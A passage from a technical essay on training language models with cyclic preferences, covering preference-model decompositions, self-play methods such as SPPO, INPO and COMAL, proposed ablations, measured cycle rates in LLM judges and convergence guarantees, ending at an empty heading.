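Both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used the same data. The preference model was 8.3 points more accurate on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. It reads both answers at once, so it can compare them line by line, which would help even if its preferences were perfectly transitive. This difference in accuracy is enough to explain why iterative DPO gained 5.4 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical problems, and only 0.2 on AlpacaEval.

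Switching from one transitive oracle to another can have effects at least as large. Dong and colleagues also ran iterative DPO with UltraRM-13B, an older reward model that is more biased toward long answers, and with their own reward model minus a penalty for each character.

| Change of oracle | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B to the newer reward model | Iterative DPO | +10.6 | +4.8 |
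| Length penalty added | Iterative DPO | +6.8 | −7.0 |
| Reward model to preference model | Iterative DPO | +0.2 | +5.4 |
| Reward model to preference model | INPO | +5.0 | +3.1 |

The first two rows involve no cycles, since every oracle there gives each response a single score. The length penalty is especially relevant because it moved the two benchmarks in opposite directions, and the interaction in Zhang and colleagues' results also had opposite signs on the two benchmarks. An interaction of +4.8 on one benchmark and −2.3 on the other could arise without cycles if the preference model and the reward model differ in how much they favour long answers and INPO follows its labels further than iterative DPO does. Zhang and colleagues don't report response lengths for these runs.

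The procedure for choosing pairs also changes with the oracle. The reward model ranks all eight responses directly, while the preference model compares them in a knockout tournament with a final check that discards some prompts. The two columns therefore differ in the number of training pairs and in how reliably those pairs contain the best and worst responses.

No one measured how cyclic the preference model's preferences are, either. Eight responses contain 56 groups of three. Choosing the winner of each pair at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these groups, or 14 on average, while a perfectly consistent oracle would produce none. Counting the cycles takes the same 28 comparisons that SPPO already uses for its win rates. If a preference model produced only one or two cycles per prompt, a game objective would have little to exploit.

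### Splitting preferences into two parts

A cleaner test would use one oracle and switch its cyclic part on and off. Huang and colleagues' paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, supplies most of what this requires. They begin with the log-odds of a preference,

s(y, y′) = log[P(y beats y′) / (1 − P(y beats y′))],

and use a theorem from game theory to split it:

s(y, y′) = f(y) − f(y′) + c(y, y′).

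Here f(y) is the average of s(y, y′) over all opponents y′. The difference f(y) − f(y′) is the transitive part and has the form of a Bradley-Terry model. The remainder c is the cyclic part. For every response, it averages to zero over opponents, so it gives no response an overall advantage.

In the three-response game, the log-odds are 2.20 for b over a, 2.20 for c over b and 1.39 for a over c. Averaging each response's log-odds against all three responses, with zero for a response against itself, gives f(a) = −0.27, f(b) = 0 and f(c) = 0.27. Subtracting this transitive part leaves 1.93 for each of b over a, c over b and a over c, the same cycle as in rock, paper, scissors. Without the cyclic part, c beats b 57% of the time and a 63% of the time, so c is a Condorcet winner and the Nash policy always chooses it. Restoring the cyclic part makes the Nash policy mix all three responses.

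The split depends on which opponents the average includes. If a policy produces responses a, b and c 20%, 50% and 30% of the time, and the average uses those weights, the transitive gap between c and a rises from 0.54 to 1.50. An experiment should therefore fix the population of responses in advance, for instance by sampling them from the starting model.

Huang and colleagues' Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) learns the two parts with separate outputs of one language model. Its formula is

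s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′).

The reward r(y) is a single number. The vector v(y) has length one, and W is a skew-symmetric matrix, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the last term. In two dimensions, this term is the sine of the angle between the two vectors, up to a scale that depends on the prompt. Three responses whose vectors are evenly spaced around a circle form a cycle. An earlier design, the General Preference Model (GPM), uses only this last term. Huang and colleagues prove that a two-dimensional GPM can't represent a cycle plus a fourth response that beats all three members, but HRC can, by giving the fourth response a high reward.

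The test of HRC used artificial preferences built from UltraFeedback, whose annotations rate each response on several qualities. Three responses form a cycle because a different quality decides each comparison, and a fourth response beats all three. Accuracy rose in two stages. A model that has learned only that the fourth response wins gets three of the six pairs right and guesses the other three, for an expected accuracy of 75%. HRC reached 75% faster than a four-dimensional GPM and ended with higher accuracy, while the two-dimensional GPM never learned the cycles. The result confirms that HRC can represent both a dominant response and a cycle, but the cycles were built into the data.

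On RewardBench 2, where a model must find the correct answer among four, the gains were modest. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, HRC averaged 57.6%, compared with 55.9% for a Bradley-Terry model and 56.4% for the better GPM. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, HRC averaged 71.0% and both baselines 70.1%. Huang and colleagues highlight the benchmark's section on ties between equally good answers, where HRC with the Llama model scored 74.51% and both baselines 73.53%. Those percentages fit a set of 102 questions, so the difference is a single question. Choosing correct answers over incorrect ones doesn't involve cycles, so these gains may come from a more flexible model.

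### How clean is the switch?

Setting the last term of HRC to zero is a valid way to remove cycles only if the vectors v(y) average to zero, because otherwise the term also favours some responses overall. Huang and colleagues checked this for their two-dimensional version on Gemma and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), whose length of 0.53 is large for an average of unit vectors. They acknowledge that the supposedly cyclic term may contain some transitive preference.

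The problem has a simple algebraic solution. Call the average vector m. Because W is skew-symmetric,

v(y)ᵀWv(y′) = (v(y) − m)ᵀ W (v(y′) − m) + v(y)ᵀWm − v(y′)ᵀWm.

The last two terms are a difference between scores of single responses, so they belong in the reward. Adding v(y)ᵀWm to r(y) and replacing v(y) with v(y) − m leaves every prediction unchanged and makes the second part purely cyclic. The average must be over responses to the same prompt, since preferences are only comparable within a prompt.

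Huang and colleagues' policy experiments come close to using the switch. Their training method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), is SPPO with an oracle that changes from round to round. In round t, its score is

s_t = (1 + λ/√t) · transitive part + (1 − λ/√t) · cyclic part.

At λ = 0 this is ordinary SPPO. At λ = 1, their main setting, the first round doubles the transitive part and removes the cyclic part, which later rounds gradually restore. The idea is to teach general quality first and finer trade-offs later. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three rounds with five responses per prompt and tried nine values of λ. For five of those values, the table shows the weights in each round and the final length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The starting model scored 33.1.

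| λ | Transitive weight | Cyclic weight | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | 37.3 |
| −1 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.7 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.6 |
| 1 | 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.9 |
| 2 | 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.2 |

The last row reverses the direction of every cycle in all three rounds, and the policy still finished within half a point of ordinary SPPO. The first row reverses the reward instead, so the oracle prefers the responses that the reward part scores lower, yet the policy improved by 4.1 points. A purely cyclic signal shouldn't raise overall quality, so either the cyclic term contains much transitive preference, as the nonzero average suggests, or training on the policy's own samples raises this score almost regardless of the labels. A run with random labels would distinguish these explanations.

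After the first round, the runs at λ = 1 and λ = 0 differ in whether the oracle includes the cyclic term. Removing the term raised the AlpacaEval score by 0.6 points with the preference model trained from Gemma and by 1.3 with the one trained from Llama. On Arena-Hard, the score fell by 2.6 points with the Gemma model and rose by 0.3 with the Llama model. These changes are small and inconsistent, and they also reflect the doubled transitive weight.

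No run keeps the cyclic part off for all three rounds. The nearest substitute is SPPO with a separately trained Bradley-Terry model. With the Llama-based oracles, it scored 40.56 on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.62 for SPPO with the full HRC model. With the Gemma-based oracles, SPPO with the full model led by 2.9 points. But separately trained oracles differ in accuracy, and switching off the cyclic part of a single oracle is supposed to remove that confound. The accuracy gap between these oracles on RewardBench 2 was also larger for Gemma.

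Using the switch to test a game objective would take four runs: iterative DPO and INPO, each with the cyclic part on and off. Huang and colleagues compared SPPO only with variants of itself, not with a reward-based method. Removing the cyclic part also makes the oracle less confident, so single verdicts become much noisier. In the three-response game, win rates change from 90%, 90% and 80% to 57%, 57% and 63%. Multiplying the transitive part by about 5.3 restores the average size of the log-odds and gives win rates of 81%, 81% and 95%. With that correction, any lead INPO has should disappear when the cyclic part is off if it comes from cycles, and remain if it comes from INPO's loss, reference policy or tuning.

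## What can tasks with built-in cyclic preferences reveal?

Switching off the cyclic part of a learned oracle works only if that part has been correctly separated from the rest. An artificial task avoids this problem. The experimenter writes a table of how often each kind of response beats each other kind, and a program samples every verdict from it. With this table, the experimenter can set how cyclic the preferences are and calculate the Nash policy.

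### Three responses with a known solution

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The last column averages each row, which gives that response's win rate against an opponent that picks one of the three responses at random.

| Win rate (%) | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 70 | 43 |
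| C | 60 | 30 | 50 | 47 |
| Nash policy | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A has the highest average win rate because it beats B so often. A single Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs scores A at 0.55, C at 0 and B at −0.14. These scores imply that A beats C 63% of the time, but the true rate is 40%. A policy that maximises the scores always gives A, so it loses 60% of the time to an opponent that always gives C.

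For a cycle of three responses, Swamy and colleagues give a simple formula for the Nash policy. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, where the margin is the win rate minus the loss rate. The margin between B and C is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is A's weight. B's weight is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and C's is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Dividing by their sum, 1.4, gives probabilities of 2/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 4/7 for C. Against an opponent who always gives A, this policy wins

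(2/7)(0.5) + (1/7)(0.1) + (4/7)(0.6) = 0.5

of the time, and the same calculation gives one half for B and C.

Tuning the KL penalty can't make the two objectives agree here. With a uniform reference policy, reward maximisation gives A most often and B least often at every penalty strength. The Nash policy gives C most often.

Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result with another table, in which a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The Nash policy gives a, b and c with probabilities 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. Their proof assumes that the reward model scores a and c equally, but a Bradley-Terry fit would score c higher, since c wins 50% of the time against random opponents and a wins 40%. This strengthens their conclusion, because the reward-maximising policy would give c more often than a, whereas the Nash policy gives a 2.5 times as often as c.

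In a task with built-in cyclic preferences, the control has to be a reward fitted once. Iterative DPO should be tested as a third method, because it refits its scores every round and so also reacts to the cycle. If iterative DPO did as well as the game-based method and both beat the fixed reward, the benefit would come from comparing responses with those of the current policy, which doesn't require a loss derived from game theory.

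### A dose-response test

An experiment can vary the strength of the cycle to check whether an effect grows with it and disappears without it, like a dose-response test in medicine. The simplest way is to change A's chance of beating C and leave the rest of the table alone. Once that chance passes 50%, A beats both other responses and becomes a Condorcet winner, so the two objectives agree.

The table compares the Nash policy with a policy that maximises the fixed reward. A policy's worst-case win rate is its win rate against the opponent that does best against it.

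| A's chance against C | Nash policy: A, B, C | Worst case, Nash policy | Worst case, fixed reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24%, 29%, 47% | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 30% | 25%, 25%, 50% | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 40% | 29%, 14%, 57% | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 45% | 31%, 8%, 62% | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| 55% | Always A | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | Always A | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The fixed reward picks A in every row. Below 20% it would pick C instead, so the range should stop before that.

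As the percentage rises past 50%, the Nash policy jumps from giving A about a third of the time to always giving A. The loss from ignoring the cycle, however, shrinks smoothly to zero. Near 50%, a policy can be far from the Nash policy and lose almost nothing, so the worst-case win rate is a better outcome measure than the distance between the two policies. A win rate against random opponents would be misleading, because at 40% the policy that always gives A would score 60% and the Nash policy 50%.

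In an invented example, a game-based method leads the fixed-reward control by 20 points when A has a 30% chance of beating C, and by 4 points when that chance is 70%. The second case has no cycle, so its 4-point lead must come from the loss, the reference policy, the tuning or chance. If these causes contribute equally in both cases, the cycle accounts for the other 16 points in the first. If the lead stayed at 20 points across the whole range of A's chances against C, the game objective would not explain it.

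Raising A's chance against C has a side effect, because it also makes A a stronger response overall. Its average win rate rises from 60% to 65% as its chance against C goes from 40% to 55%, which could make the task easier for every method. There are two ways around this:

- **Scale only the cyclic part of the log-odds.** This keeps each response's average log-odds constant. In the example, A becomes a Condorcet winner when the cyclic part falls below about 65% of its original strength. At 60%, A beats B 85% of the time and C 51% of the time, while B still beats C 60% of the time although C has the better average. A table can therefore have a large cyclic part and still give both objectives the same solution.
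- **Add a fourth response that beats the other three.** The cycle stays exactly as it was, but the Nash policy ignores it and always gives the new response. Huang and colleagues built data with this structure from UltraFeedback, though they used it to train preference models and not policies.

A KL penalty blurs the threshold because each policy keeps giving some of the responses it would otherwise drop. The expected curve should therefore come from the regularised solution at the penalty strength in use, which is a small calculation with only three kinds of response.

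The test also works on a language model if a program can sort responses into kinds, such as a single paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The oracle looks up the two kinds and draws a winner with the listed probability. The starting model has to produce each kind fairly often. If only one in a thousand responses is a table, fewer than 1% of eight-sample batches will contain one. The methods would then differ mostly in how soon they sampled a table.

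### Published tasks with known cycles

Swamy and colleagues trained policies on cyclic preferences in 2024. Their simplest task has three actions and no prompts. Three groups of people each care about only one pair of actions, and pooling the groups creates the cycle. If the groups make up 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7 of the population, A beats B 79% of the time, B beats C 64% and C beats A 57%. These preferences are a milder version of those in the worked example, and the Nash policy is the same.

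A small neural network was trained with PPO for 50 million steps in two ways. In the self-play version, the reward for an action was its win rate against the last 1,000 actions. In the other, the reward came from a Bradley-Terry model refitted after every 16 policy updates. Averaged over the whole run, the self-play version's choices matched the Nash policy almost exactly for a range of group sizes. The reward-model version typically settled on a single action.

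The theory of the game objective predicts this result, but the comparison doesn't isolate the objective. The reward model was also refitted during training, so in principle it could have followed the changing win rates, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, refitting less often made the policy settle early on an arbitrary action, while refitting more often made training unstable. They also gave the reward-model version a bonus for varied behaviour 100 times as large as the self-play version's, because a smaller one led to early collapse. The experiment is good evidence that self-play was easier to get working on cyclic preferences, but weaker evidence about what a well-behaved iterative reward model would have done.

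Every table in the task also contains a cycle, since all three groups have members. The nearest thing to a test without cycles is the researchers' experiments with simulated robots, where a true reward decided which of two attempts was better. Self-play matched or beat the reward-model version in these experiments, with 1 million oracle calls compared to the reward-model version's 2.5 million. When the researchers flipped some verdicts at random, self-play performed about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. Self-play can therefore have an advantage without any cycle, and noise can reverse that advantage. Freezing the reward model partway through training consistently lowered performance on these tasks, further evidence that fresh labels matter when preferences are transitive.

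Another task from Swamy and colleagues has infinitely many options arranged in a circle. A simulated four-legged robot walks across a plane, and an attempt loses to one that ends in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it around the circle. A smaller part of the preference rewards distance from the centre, up to a radius of 10. Every direction loses to some other direction, so by symmetry the Nash policy picks directions uniformly. The trained robot kept moving around a circle of about that radius, covering all directions over training. But the policy at any one moment apparently favoured a particular direction, so an opponent could have beaten it by aiming slightly further round. Swamy and colleagues couldn't compute the exact Nash policy for this task, so they judged how well the robot matched it from the shape of the robot's path.

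In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the INPO team) tested their General Preference Model (GPM) on the kind of UltraFeedback cycle that Huang and colleagues later used, in which a different quality decides each comparison. They trained GPM and a Bradley-Terry model on each of four datasets of 216 to 363 examples, starting from Gemma-2B-it and making 50 passes over the data.

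| Qualities in the cycle | Bradley-Terry accuracy | GPM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing. A fairer baseline is 66.7%, because a ranking of three responses in a cycle can get at most two of the three comparisons right. Three of the four Bradley-Terry models came close to that maximum. The test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so GPM's perfect accuracy shows that it can represent a cycle that a single score per response can't, but not how often such cycles arise when one standard decides every comparison.

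The same paper also used both kinds of oracle to train policies on ordinary prompts with no built-in cycle, and there an oracle's ability to represent cycles brought no clear benefit. After three rounds of SPPO from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, policies trained with GPM had lower length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 than those trained with the Bradley-Terry model: 36.1% against 40.0% with the 2-billion-parameter oracles, and 39.5% against 42.6% with the 8-billion-parameter ones. Without the length correction, the GPM policies were ahead by 3.5 and 0.7 points, but their answers were 17% and 22% longer.

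None of these experiments trains a language model on a known preference table at several doses. Swamy and colleagues trained policies on cycles but used small networks and no text. The two papers that built cycles from text fitted preference models to them but did not train policies on them.

### How often do real oracles produce cycles?

Even a clear effect in an artificial task would matter little in practice if real oracles rarely produced cycles. Cycles are hard to count because noise and position bias both create ones that aren't in the underlying preferences.

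Take a perfectly transitive oracle that follows the Bradley-Terry model, in which A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 94% of the time. With one verdict per pair, a cycle appears if the verdicts happen to go round in either direction:

(0.8)(0.8)(0.06) + (0.2)(0.2)(0.94) ≈ 0.075.

So 7.5% of triples look cyclic even though no cycle exists. The figure rises to 25% if the three responses are equally good. Repeating each comparison reduces this noise, but weak preferences need many repetitions, since a 60% win rate still has a standard error of about 5 points after 100 verdicts.

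Position bias can produce a cycle without any noise. Suppose three responses are equally good and the judge chooses the first one it reads 60% of the time. If the experimenter shows the pairs as A then B, B then C, and C then A, the table will show A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, each 60% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the cycle.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took both precautions. On AlpacaEval's instructions, they compared answers from three models at a time, showed the judge every pair in both orders, queried it twice per order and averaged its probabilities. For long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates for three newer judges among the triples it treats as testable. If B beats both A and C, the comparison of A with C can't complete a cycle, so the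 triple isn't testable.

| Judge | Material | Cycle rate | Rate for random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | Long-form answers | 4.7% | 50% |
| Llama-4 | Long-form answers | 12.2% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long-form answers | 15.3% | 50% |

The last column assumes that the long-form rates exclude untestable triples, as the definition implies. If they do, and the three answers are in random order, the rates correspond to roughly 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

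GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles at close to the random rate, and position bias affected more than 96% of its instructions, so its cycles are weak evidence about its preferences. Position bias explains only part of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles. Averaging both orders reduced them by 17 to 44% compared with showing each pair in one random order, but some remained even on instructions where the order never changed its choice. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

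GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles was highest, at 8.5%, when the three models were similar in quality. This matters for self-play, which compares several samples from one policy and so mostly compares responses of similar quality. But the differences between such responses are small, and Xu and colleagues count a weak cycle the same as a strong one. They found no cycle among 20 models after averaging over all the instructions.

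If 8.5% of prompts had a cycle as strong as the one in the worked example, where ignoring it loses 10 points in the worst case, the average loss would be less than one point. However, these rates are for triples of responses, not prompts. A policy can give many more than three responses to a prompt, which creates more chances for a cycle, but a cycle among mediocre responses has no effect if a better response beats them all. It would be more useful to measure the share of prompts with no Condorcet winner among the policy's own samples.

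### Noise or structure?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) directly tested whether noise could explain the inconsistencies. Seven open models compared 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four versions of the prompt.

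Their test checks for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. Any model with one score per item and independent, identically distributed noise meets this condition. The researchers fitted the best single ordering they could, simulated verdicts from it, and compared the violations in those verdicts with the violations in the models' answers. In nearly all cases, the models' answers violated the condition more than noise could explain, and the result held when the researchers looked at one prompt and one order at a time.

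Preferences can violate the condition without forming a cycle. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, the condition fails, but A is still a Condorcet winner and both objectives select it. Some of the violations were cycles. In the moral dilemmas, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

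Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers combine several consistent orderings, much as an election combines the rankings of different voters. On the moral dilemmas, their fitted model needed between 1.0 and 4.9 effective orderings for the language models and 2.6 for human votes. This explanation seems more plausible for moral questions than for city populations and half-lives, where the violations also appeared even though a correct order exists and any cycle is an error.

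For an ablation, that distinction doesn't change the mechanism, because a game-based method responds to any cycles in its oracle, including those that come from mistakes. It does affect whether the resulting policy is desirable. *ELSPR* (2025) treats cycles in an evaluator's preferences as flaws and filters them out of its training data. An oracle trained on the filtered data would have fewer cycles for a game objective to respond to.

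Cycles may also become rarer as models improve. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the chosen one. The more capable models had fewer cycles. Several of the 20 models had a large position bias, which may account for some of the cycles. Choosing a task is different from judging a response, so this is indirect evidence about oracles. It also doesn't bear on cycles that come from pooling the preferences of people who disagree, which better judges would reproduce faithfully.

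### Can a language model play a mixture?

When preferences are cyclic, the Nash policy has to vary its responses to the same prompt. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found that they did this poorly, even though language models sample their output at random.

The main experiment uses a game in which the row player wins more by matching the column player's action, and the column player wins more by not matching. Raising the row player's prize for one of the matches should leave the row player's strategy at 50-50, because the column player's prizes determine that strategy. When the raised prize was eight times the base amount, the models that reasoned before answering chose the action for that match 95 to 99.7% of the time. In all the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the models worked out the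 equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action.

In a second task, the prompt stated the probabilities. When these were unequal and reasoning was switched on, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each chose the more likely action in all 3,840 replies. When the models were shown their previous choices, they filled quotas instead of drawing independently. For example, when Gemma 4 was told to choose one letter with probability one third, it chose that letter exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent draws would give that count in about 12.

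A random-number tool fixed most of this, cutting the average error in the second task from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. But in the game, some models often did not use the tool. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had studied them could still earn 4 to 14% more than at equilibrium.

Preference optimization may still be able to produce a mixture despite these results. The models in Foster's experiments had to recognise a game, work out a strategy and carry it out, with no training on the task. A policy in a preference game does none of this. The loss changes its output probabilities directly, so the policy needs no understanding of the game to give C with probability 4/7. Swamy and colleagues' small networks also had no concept of equilibrium.

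The experiments show that overall action frequencies can make a predictable policy look mixed. When both players' positions were equivalent, Gemma 4, as the row player, chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so Gemma 4 chose each action half the time overall. A trained policy could do something similar by always giving A on 2/7 of the prompts, B on 1/7 and C on the rest. Its totals would match the Nash policy exactly, but an opponent who saw the prompt could predict every response. Researchers therefore need to sample each prompt many times. With 100 samples, the standard error for a share of 57% is about 5 points.

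Sampling temperature also matters, because many applications use lower temperatures, which make likely outputs more likely. If a single token decides which kind of response follows, a temperature of 0.5 squares the three probabilities and rescales them, so 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7 become 4/21, 1/21 and 16/21. An opponent who always gives B then wins 58% of the time, close to the 60% that C achieves against a policy that always gives A. At a temperature of zero, the trained policy always gives C and loses to B 70% of the time, which is worse than the reward-maximising policy it was meant to improve on.

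## How can convergence of the final policy be tested?

A policy that can mix its responses still has to learn the right proportions and keep them. Most game-based methods have a convergence proof, but some of these proofs apply to an average of policies, which nobody deploys, and others apply to a game with a KL penalty, whose equilibrium differs from that of the game without the penalty.

### When the average converges and the last policy doesn't

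A self-play run produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, π_T. Average-iterate convergence means that the average of these policies approaches equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence means that π_T itself approaches equilibrium. This matters more in practice because developers usually release the last policy.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. If the strongest opponent beats the policy with probability w, the gap is the opponent's win rate minus the policy's, or w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. A Nash policy has a gap of 0, and a policy that some opponent always beats has a gap of 1.

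In rock-paper-scissors, the average policy and the last policy can behave differently. This example uses the multiplicative weights update with η = 0.25, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(4 × its win rate against the current policy) in each round, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The Nash policy gives each response with probability 1/3, and training starts near that policy.

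| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 47.7% | 22.1% | 58.7% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 36.6% | 53.9% | 63.6% |
| 6 | 32.6% | 2.7% | 64.7% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 94.7% |

Over eight rounds, the policy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and ends much further from equilibrium than it began. An opponent who always plays paper beats the last policy 95% of the time. No opponent beats the average of all nine policies more than 56% of the time.

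The outward movement doesn't depend on the step size. With Z_t as the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one, the update is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp[(P(y beats π_t) − ½)/η] / Z_t,

and so the distance from the Nash policy π* changes by

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − [P(π* beats π_t) − ½]/η.

The last term is zero, because the Nash policy of rock-paper-scissors wins half the time against every policy. Z_t is an average of exponentials whose exponents average to zero, so it is at least 1, and it equals 1 only at equilibrium. The distance therefore grows in every round, and smaller steps only slow the growth. The same holds in any game whose Nash policy gives every response positive probability.

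Averaging has a guarantee, but it only becomes informative after many rounds. In their paper on optimistic mirror descent, Zhang and colleagues prove that T rounds of multiplicative weights with a suitable step size bring the average policy's duality gap below 4√(D/T). D is the largest KL divergence that any policy can have from the starting one, which equals −log of the smallest starting probability. The gap can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 16D. If the least likely response has a starting probability of e^(−100), that takes more than 1,600 rounds, while language models are often trained for only three.

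Researchers can sample exactly from the average of several language models by choosing one saved model at random for each prompt. Liu and colleagues object that averaging would require serving all the models at once, but with this method only the chosen model has to run. Storing hundreds of models would take a lot of space, but after three rounds researchers could easily evaluate the average alongside the last policy.

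### Two equilibria, and a way from one to the other

A KL penalty stops the spiral by pulling every update back towards the starting model, but it also changes the policy that training converges to. With a penalty of strength τ, that policy is the penalised fixed point derived earlier, and an opponent not subject to the penalty can usually beat it more than half the time.

Liu and colleagues propose COMAL, which uses the penalised game as a stepping stone. It solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and solves again. This is a version of the proximal point method from optimisation theory. Each stage computes

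π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(P(y beats π_new)/τ).

Multiplicative weights uses the same formula with π_old as the opponent. Scoring responses against the new policy is enough to turn the outward spiral inward. Liu and colleagues prove that for any Nash policy π* of the original game and any τ,

KL(π* ‖ π_new) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_old) − KL(π_new ‖ π_old),

so each stage brings the policy closer to equilibrium by at least the distance it moves.

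Their three-response game, in which earlier sections showed iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO going in circles, makes a good worked example. Solving the penalised game exactly at τ = 0.1, and then updating the reference twice more, gives these policies:

| Policy | a | b | c | Best opponent's win rate | KL(π* ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 64.0% | 0.122 |
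| First penalised equilibrium | 27.5% | 28.0% | 44.5% | 52.9% | 0.021 |
| Second | 35.9% | 23.9% | 40.2% | 52.5% | 0.004 |
| Third | 38.0% | 25.8% | 36.2% | 50.7% | 0.001 |
| Nash policy π* | 36.4% | 27.3% | 36.4% | 50.0% | 0 |

INPO never updates the starting model in its penalty, so it stops at the first penalised equilibrium, where an opponent who always gives c wins 52.9% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, INPO's duality gap levelled off, while COMAL's shrank by about ten orders of magnitude over 200 reference updates with 25 INPO steps each. Those 25 steps solve each penalised game only approximately, which their theory allows if the errors shrink quickly enough.

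The full convergence theorem assumes an equilibrium that includes every response the starting policy can give. This is hard to accept for language models, which give every string some probability, though Liu and colleagues call the assumption mild. Gibberish that loses to every sensible answer can't be part of an equilibrium that also includes sensible answers. The inequality above holds without this assumption, so COMAL should still never move away from a Nash policy when it solves each stage exactly.

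### What INPO's guarantee says about a trained model

Zhang and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for INPO in the penalised game:

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 32C² / (τ²(T + 1)).

Here π* is the penalised equilibrium. C is the larger of 1 and τB, where B limits how far any response's log-probability can move from the starting model's. The experiments used η = 0.005 and τ = η/3, or about 0.0017, for three rounds. With C at its smallest possible value of 1, the bound is

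32 / (0.00167² × 4) ≈ 2.9 million.

Counting the starting model as π₁, as the paper's algorithm does, lowers it to 2.3 million.

The untrained starting model, π_ref, already satisfies a much tighter bound than INPO's. At the penalised equilibrium π*, an opponent can't gain by switching to π_ref, so P(π_ref beats π*) + τ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is at most ½. KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is therefore at most 1/(2τ), or 300. INPO's bound would take about 38,400 rounds to fall to 300, so after three rounds it gives no information about the trained model.

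Because the bound depends on τ squared, the calculation is right only if the code and the theorem measure τ on the same scale. The theorem uses win rates between 0 and 1 and the log-probabilities of whole responses. Zhang and colleagues' published loss does too, with a target gap of 1/(2η) = 100. A program that averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of a 300-token response would have an effective τ 300 times smaller and a bound 90,000 times larger. A mismatch in the other direction would have to be enormous to make the bound useful. For the bound after three rounds to be tighter than the one that already holds for the starting model, τ would have to be at least 16, and a penalty that strong would keep the equilibrium within a KL divergence of 0.03 from the starting model.

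Zhang and colleagues also kept η at 3τ in their experiments, whereas the theorem's schedule raises it every round, from 1.5τ to 2τ to 2.5τ and so on. For a constant η, their proof bounds the distance after each round by the previous distance times 1 − τ/η, plus 8C²/η². That last term is 320,000 at these settings.

Liu and colleagues prove a faster convergence rate for the same update, but only for small steps. In the notation used here, 1/η can be at most τ/(τ² + ½), which is about 0.0033 when τ is 0.0017. The actual value was 200, about 60,000 times larger. Even at the largest step the theorem covers, halving the distance would take about 250,000 rounds at the guaranteed rate. The limit is cautious, since INPO converged in the three-response game with a step of 0.3 when the theorem allowed 0.196, but that small excess doesn't justify dismissing a factor of 60,000. Experiments are needed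 to determine whether three rounds of INPO come near an equilibrium.

### COMAL on language models

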